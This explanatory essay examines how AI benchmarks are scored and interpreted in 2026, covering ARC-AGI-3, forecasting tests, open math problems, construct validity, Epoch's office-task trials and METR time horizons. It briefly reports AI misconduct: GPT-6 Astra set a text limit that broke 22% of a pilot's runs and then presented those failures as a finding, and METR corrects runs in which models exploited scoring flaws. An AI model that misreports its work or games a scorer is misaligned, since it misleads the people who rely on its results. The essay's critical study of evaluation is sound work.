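The scores alone are weak evidence of whether the model or the software around it is responsible for a result. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 could be so much larger because Anthropic trained its model on games, because Thinking Machines trained its model on puzzles, or because ARC Prize tested the two in different harnesses.

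Leaks are another possibility, because ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it compares each model's public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the semi-private games as much harder than the public ones, and Opus 4.8 did score lower on them, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. A leak could cause such a reversal, but so could a better estimate of how hard the games are, and the policy doesn't explain the change.

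### What "100% solvable by humans" means

"Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," ARC Prize announced at the launch. The human half of that comparison needs a lot of explanation.

The players were members of the public who came to a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 players, and the paper reports 486. ARC Prize kept any game that at least two players finished, so "100% solvable" does not mean that a typical person can finish every game.

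In the published results for the 25 public games, all 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80. Adding up the whole table gives 145 completed games out of 342 attempts, or 42%. On 15 of the 25 games, most players failed.

These people may not have reached the limit of their ability. They got at least $115 for turning up and only $5 for each game they finished. Their unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although they had at least 20 minutes, so many of them probably gave up. ARC Prize left out some sessions in which people had obviously made little effort, though.

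The number of moves a model has to match is the median among people who finished the level, so on late levels it reflects the strongest or most patient players. Only two people finished the ninth and last level of bp35, which makes up a fifth of the game's score, and the baseline there is the slower player's move count.

ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player on each level, an even higher standard. It switched to the median player shortly after the launch, because one lucky early choice could give a player an unbeatable move count. At the same time, it raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player needed 10 moves on a level, the median player 15 and a model 30, switching to the median raises the model's score for that level from (10 ÷ 30)², or 11%, to (15 ÷ 30)², or 25%.

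The change can double a level's score, but it had little effect on the totals because the March models completed so few levels. ARC Prize put the effect at about half a percentage point. It must have been smaller for most of the launch models, since three of the four scored below 0.5% even after the change. The new baseline probably doesn't explain Astra's success either. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it would probably have done well against the second-best player too.

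OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because people finished 42% of their attempts and earned partial credit on others. By this estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept scored about four-fifths as high as the average tester in July. The official leaderboard at the time listed the model at 7.8%, on a scale where people supposedly score 100%.

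### What the low scores and the rise show about learning

In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why the models were failing. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common problems. Models saw what a button did without working out the wider rule, mistook a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Frogger, or won a level without learning how the game worked.

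Some of this now looks like a product of the test conditions. GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect in the game ar25, then drifted to theories about Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This could easily happen if the model kept losing its earlier reasoning. A better memory would hardly have helped Opus 4.7, which won the first level of ka59 with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then kept applying that idea on the second level, where it no longer worked.

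Keeping the reasoning tripled Sol's score on the public games. The same gain would still have left the best launch score below 2%, so the March models were bad at these games in a simple setup. But Opus 4.6 nearly matched people on a variant of tr87 once it could search its own history, so a score of zero was poor evidence that it couldn't learn such a game.

The scoring formula also hid progress. Opus 4.7 needed 136 moves to finish the first level of ar25 and never stated the rule. Opus 4.8 had worked out the rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 moves. That is a large improvement in learning, but the first of the eight levels is worth at most 2.8% of the game's score. ARC Prize later noticed that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore stay near zero while models improve on the early levels, then rise sharply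 once the models start to finish games.

Still, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks happened within the standard harness, so memory features can't account for it. Astra had to discover the rules of the games it played, and in its notes it invented a shorthand for the objects, their positions and its planned moves. Unless the semi-private games leaked, it was learning during the test, which is what ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure.

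It is less clear how far this ability extends. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general tests, the same as its predecessor, although it improved at long office tasks. These results could mean that Astra became much better at keeping track of long tasks without improving at everything, or that it had practiced on many games. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what OpenAI trained it on.

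## Forecasts and unsolved problems as tests

Testers can rule out leaked answers by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. One kind is a forecast, such as whether the US central bank will cut interest rates next month, which has no answer until the bank decides. Another is an open problem in mathematics, which has an answer but no written proof that a model could have trained on.

The tester can be sure that the answer is new to the model, but the type of question may be familiar. The model may have learned useful background, such as how often the central bank has cut rates before or which methods worked on similar problems. It may also have practiced on thousands of old forecasts or proofs.

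### From a probability to a score

A forecaster gives a probability, and a single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good forecast. Testers therefore average a penalty over many questions. The most common penalty is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability that the event will happen, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model makes three forecasts:

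| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut in March | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| New prime minister by June | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| Record wheat price this year | 20% | no | 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence makes a model's score worse (higher) on average. If a model estimates that an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead gives an expected score of 0.25.

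Average scores are hard to interpret when some questions are much more predictable than others. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but cannot predict the coin flips averages 0.125. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) average, although the first can foresee rare events such as disasters.

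### How three forecasting tests work

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced the best-known live test, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, describes how it now works:

1. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. A program generates the other half from templates, using databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia data.
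2. The organizers record each market's price ten days before the deadline and show it to the forecasters. The price amounts to the crowd's probability.
3. Forecasters submit their probabilities, and the organizers score them as the outcomes become known.
4. On market questions, the organizers subtract the Brier score of the market price on deadline day. A result of zero means the forecaster did exactly as well as that price.

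The human comparison comes from 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, who answered one round in July 2024.

Prophet Arena also takes its events from live markets. Its organizers schedule several prediction times before each event, so that models can update their forecasts, and give every model the same background information (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025). Sharing this information makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the search for information, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes as arguably the most important part of forecasting.

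FutureX releases new forecasting questions every week. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) lists its four levels, which range from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones about volatile quantities. The top level counts for 40% of the score and the bottom level for 10%. Because the questions differ so much from week to week, systems are mainly compared with others that entered the same week.

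### The 2026 standings

In April 2026, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI systems on ForecastBench's market questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

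The April scores below come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The August scores and both figures for the market price come from Dominus. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on deadline day | 76.3 | 72.3 |

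The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points although they made no new forecasts. The published index depends partly on how difficult the whole pool of questions was for the markets, and the pool had become harder. This lowers everyone's score, so it doesn't explain why an AI system took the lead. The best system in April scored half a point below the market price, and the best in August scored more than four points above it.

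The comparison relies on limited human data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and the AI systems answered entirely different questions. FRI's test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI is comparing steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. FRI listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new superforecaster round for the fall.

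Another objection, from a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is that the test compares a single model with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. This objection applies less to Cassi, which also combines several forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in July that the very best human forecasters were still ahead, and expected parity in about six months.

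### Why researchers ask about the past

Live forecasting tests are slow to produce results. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a question about an event a year away takes a year to resolve. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers who want faster results use backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, using only information from before they occurred. But this brings back the risk that information about the outcomes will leak to the model.

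Search can expose a model to information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before the award. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because the search engine ranks them using more recent data. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

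Training data can also include information from after a model's stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues changed the prompt to say that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting as early as October.

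A question can also reveal its outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the researcher already has the answer can deduce that it is "no". Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. On one set of questions made from news reports, simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by using such clues.

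Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown these flaws inflated any particular result. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) defends careful backtesting, reporting that scores on past FutureX questions were consistent with live scores from a week in May. That is reassuring, but a small leak could go unnoticed because there was only one week of live results and the questions vary in difficulty.

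*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) was more skeptical of claims that AI systems had matched superforecasters. In the best study it reviewed, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. But the researchers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and their live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

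### Many questions, one event

Live tests remove these leaks, but a model can still score well by luck because one event may decide the answers to many questions. Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 US presidential election as an example. Suppose the election is a toss-up and a test has 100 questions about US policy in 2025, each with a 90% chance of "yes" if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does.

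An honest forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first party will win, and says 90% to every question, can expect to score 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, for an average of 0.41. The gambler does worse on average but has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin. If dozens of models enter with different assumptions, a lucky gambler will probably come first.

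Repeating the test over separate periods would expose the gambler, but that takes even longer.

### Copying the market price

Since ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, a model can do well by repeating it. FRI runs its own simple models with and without the price. According to Dominus, these models typically score 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse.

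Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 did significantly worse. Dominus calls this losing to the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on deadline day, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a copier. Only Cassi and the superforecasters showed signs of beating the market, and with so many entries tested, two such results could arise by chance. (They deserve more attention than that suggests, because other people had singled them out beforehand.)

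Some superforecasters also copied the market. They saw the prices too, and some of them explained their forecasts by saying the market looked about right. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters on how much they improve on the crowd. ForecastBench already does this by subtracting the market's score, but its published index adds a constant back, which obscures the comparison. A score of 68 therefore looks respectable even though copying the market would score higher.

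### Judgment or base rates

Answering many forecasting questions mostly means finding the base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. About half of an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a database of armed conflicts and asked about changes in particular places. FRI, which runs ForecastBench, says that models may have an advantage on database questions, which involve looking up a lot of data.

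Market questions require more judgment, but about half are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considers those nearly settled. *AIA Forecaster* also criticizes the relevance of some live questions, such as those on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, without knowing anything useful about individual cases. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the others 0.5%. If one of the front-runners wins, the second forecast is clearly more useful, but its calibration is worse. Its Brier score is better, but only slightly, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

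Good forecasting is evidence of broad knowledge and some judgment, because forecasters must work out which past cases are similar enough to supply a base rate. It is weaker evidence of an ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, where similar cases are hard to find. Consistently beating prediction markets on uncertain questions would be stronger evidence, because market prices already reflect the obvious base rates. The best systems have only begun to show signs of this, and their scores come from pipelines that combine search tools with several models rather than from a single model.

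### Collections of unsolved problems

Testers can't mark an open problem against an answer key, so they need another way to recognize a correct answer.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 problems whose solutions a program can check. In one, the model had to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a matrix is very hard to find, but a computer can check one almost instantly. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it counts.

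Most open problems require a general proof, which this format can't handle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

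GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models tested settled none. A model that finds a correct argument but can't translate it into Lean gets no credit, so these scores may understate mathematical ability.

The test also loses usable problems quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch will have to compare those models on the remaining conjectures.

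The First Proof project uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so every problem is known to have a solution. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded answers from four AI systems, and at least one answer received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Unlike a proof checker, referees can judge whether an argument is original and well explained, but someone has to organize the refereeing again for every new model.

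### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

The most famous results of 2026 came from outside these collections. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the conjecture.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move points in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always undo the move. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. Anyone with algebra software can check that the determinant is constant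 and that two different points end up in the same place.

These results show that a model can contribute something nobody knew, which no exam score could show. The model can't have recalled the answers from memory, and an examiner's mistakes can't have affected them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research.

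Solutions to unsolved problems don't show that the ideas were all new. The computer scientist Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that a key ingredient in these results is that the models have taken in all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may need only an existing method with a small change that everyone had missed. Chollet's measure counts all that reading against the model, however impressive the result.

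The results may also reflect a particular strength in finding counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observes that nearly all the most famous problems AI has solved were solved with counterexamples, though models can also prove difficult statements. He warns that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, one conjecture GPT-6 Astra disproved was that certain infinite graphs (networks of points and lines) exist under any limit of a certain kind, however strict. To disprove it, the model had to find a limit under which no such graph exists, and showing that takes a general proof about all graphs.

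### What the announcements leave out

Unlike an exam score, an announced solution does not show how often the model failed. Adamczewski and Bloom took up this criticism from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. In their own tests, with larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, including one that Erdős first considered in 1931. These runs cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled. The model also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without settling any.

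Success also varied from run to run. The model settled two of the five conjectures every time it tried and two others only once in three attempts, though an announcement of any of the five would have looked equally impressive.

The choice of problems matters too. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on known methods. The standards for including a problem can also change after AI solves it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported a solution to a problem whose author expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch no longer considered the problem notable enough and removed it in July. That may have been the right decision, but removing problems after AI has solved them makes AI's remaining record look worse.

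It is often unclear how much people contributed. In August, Epoch marked one problem as solved by humans because the team couldn't separate its own ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but people directed it. People also choose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and their test doesn't measure that.

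### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but say that using such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

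The medallists' argument is partly about measurement. When people solved a famous problem, the solution reliably came with new insights, which others discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that rapid AI solutions, announced without a proper write-up, will break this connection. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it can't work out which questions to ask.

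Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. He explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians want understanding because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems to gain understanding. He belongs to the first group and did not want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

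In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects mathematicians to build on machine-made proofs as they already build on theorems they don't fully understand. He would consider it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

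Adamczewski and Bloom defend open problems as a measure because solving them directly shows that AI can advance a field. They also accept that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions. These positions are compatible because a checked proof can be excellent evidence that a model can solve a hard new problem without being good evidence that anyone has learned much from it.

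Solving open problems is also limited evidence of *general* intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them but did badly at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, and the harness accounted for only part of that poor performance.

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes a different proxy for understanding in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). He wants mathematicians to get the kind of credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" that they have traditionally received for proving an open problem. Testers could ask models for such explanations, but human judges would have to grade them, since a proof checker can't tell whether an explanation has helped anyone understand.

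## What evidence there is that dynamic scores mean what they are said to mean

New questions, hidden games and unsolved problems make it hard for a model to answer from memory. The people who build such tests usually also claim that a high score shows something more, such as efficient learning or readiness for real work. Critics of static tests ask for evidence before they accept such claims about exam scores, and claims about dynamic scores need the same kind of evidence.

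Psychologists disagree about what evidence is needed to show that a test score means what it is said to mean, and they have three main accounts of construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares these accounts as standards for testing language models. To see how they differ, suppose someone concludes from GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness that the model learns new skills efficiently.

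### A network of expected relations

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. They called the whole set of relations a nomological network. For learning efficiency, it might include these expectations:

- Models that learn the games quickly also learn other new things quickly, such as the grammar of an invented language.
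- They tend to do well on tests of working memory, since finding a rule means keeping several clues in mind.
- Knowing a lot about existing video games makes little difference, because the designers tried to avoid resemblances to them.

A tester gives many models all the relevant tests and compares the correlations between their scores with the expected ones. If they don't match, either the test or the network of expected relationships could be wrong, and the tester can't tell which from the correlations alone. Freiesleben would often suspect the test first, because AI researchers are only starting to validate their benchmarks carefully.

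Freiesleben prefers this account to the other two, partly because it doesn't require showing that a model contains a faculty of learning. It also works better for models than for people, since a tester can run fifty benchmarks on the same model but few volunteers would sit through fifty tests.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to correlate across models because developers improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories. Almost any new test would therefore meet the first two expectations, so the third, where we expect little or no relation, is much more informative.

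Freiesleben also takes the starting network from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, although GPT-5's uneven scores already fit that theory badly. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change for models, but argues that starting from a human theory keeps words like "reasoning" close to the meanings readers expect.

### A chain of inferences

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence supports each step from a score to the use someone makes of it. For Astra, the steps might be:

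1. The harness recorded the moves correctly, and the formula gave them fair credit.
2. Astra would do about as well on other games of this type.
3. It would also learn quickly outside the games, for example when it meets an unfamiliar accounting program.
4. A company can therefore give it a new job without training it first.

The 55 semi-private games give reasonable support for step 2. There is hardly any evidence for step 3, so step 4 has little support, however precise the score is.

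This account helps people make decisions because it shows what evidence is missing and requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad and gives little help in saying what "learning efficiency" is. Kane accepted that abstract constructs usually need a network of relations behind them, so a tester can combine the two accounts.

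### A cause inside the model

Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. By this standard, the claim that Astra's score measures learning efficiency is true only if Astra has that property and it raises the score. The jump to over 98% with a different harness is a problem for the claim, since the model's weights were the same in both runs.

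Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires too much. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it did. Researchers studying the insides of models have found parts linked to specific things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. And if an ability is just a pattern of behavior, one pattern doesn't cause another, so we are back to a network of correlations.

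The case for Borsboom is that critics most often ask whether learning or practice produced the score, and an experiment can show this while correlations can't. A developer could train one of two copies of a model on thousands of similar games, then give both copies ARC-AGI-3 and several unrelated learning tasks. If the trained copy scored higher only on ARC-AGI-3, practice caused the difference. This kind of test is much easier with models than with people, who can't be copied, and it doesn't require deciding first whether models "really" have the attribute being measured.

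### What 445 papers offered as evidence

Few benchmark papers come close to meeting any of these standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

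| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence or arguments for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

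Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas. In 12.3% of the papers, all the test items came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did.

The counts depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and most of the tests that now dominate the news came out too late to be included.

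Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and new questions help mainly with two of them: preparing for contamination and dealing with the limits of reused data. A test with new questions still needs a clear definition, a representative sample of tasks, statistical comparisons and a reason to think it measures what it is said to measure. For example, they consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but not as a test of logical reasoning without further argument.

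More recent benchmarks don't seem much better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results of Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews in the October issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four others had too little published information to judge.

### ARC Prize's record of prediction

A test gains credibility if its scores reveal something important before other evidence does. ARC Prize claims this for its first two puzzle sets. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time to identify precisely when frontier AI began to reason about new problems. It also says the two sets signaled the advances behind reasoning models and coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025.

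There is some evidence for the first half of the claim. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models much larger and other benchmarks saturated one after another, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low. They then rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Because scores rose with this new method after barely rising with model size, the test probably detected a real change.

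A static exam showed the same change. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a well-known American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

The link between ARC-AGI-2 scores and the usefulness of coding agents is weaker because it rests on timing. Both rose during 2025, but so did many other things. If ARC Prize is right that the models had been trained on similar puzzles, the higher scores are also less evidence of better general reasoning.

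Low scores have a mixed record too. In April 2026, when frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the paper said that machines capable of adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still far off. A month later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A counterexample to one conjecture isn't necessarily a new paradigm, but nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggested that a model would soon produce this result.

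ARC Prize could make a stronger case by stating its predictions in advance. The best models now score close to 100% on the games when they use their developers' memory features. If those scores reflect a general ability to learn, the same models should soon be able to learn unfamiliar office software without a manual, which anyone could check.

### Tied on the index and 17 points apart at work

In one of the more direct checks of whether benchmark scores predict useful work, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

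Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

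The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. So in October, two models with similar index scores did about equally well at real work.

The prediction failed in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models. The successors roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which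 could bias the many tests that use a language model as the grader.

The 17-point lead is stronger evidence if the gap was consistent across tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, and a gap that typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so luck alone would be unlikely to produce a lead that large. If the gap typically varied by 30 points, the margin would be about 20, and luck could reasonably explain the lead.

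The two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, another test of professional work. It comes from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 fields that the firm considers especially valuable for frontier AI, such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it found the model poor at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

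Both results could be right. "Real work" covers so many activities that a research office and a chip designer may need different models. Lee also found differences between fields behind the earlier near-tie, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software. But if two carefully made tests of real work disagree about which model is better, neither score can support a claim about work in general.

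The human labels on the index also need careful interpretation. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* adds human reference points to the method behind Epoch's index. A model at the "Domain Expert" level is at least as accurate as experts who answered the same closed-ended questions in limited time. The present scale does not cover fluid intelligence or the messiness of real tasks, so the project plans to add measures of both.

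Results from 2025, now out of date for current models, show that a model can score fairly high on a broad set of abilities and still complete almost no freelance work. Scale AI had agents attempt real freelance projects, and the best one completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the quality a client would accept and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A reader of Hong and colleagues' summary pointed out that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects, although it scored 57 out of 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

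### How long a task can a model do?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

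METR finds the horizon in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it has to use an expert's estimate.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR corrects those results.
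4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, and reads off the length where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one behind Epoch's index, except that the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

If the horizon is two hours and the slope is 0.7, the model has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing one that takes about half an hour. This is why METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter and more relevant to anyone who needs dependable results.

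GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task of that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

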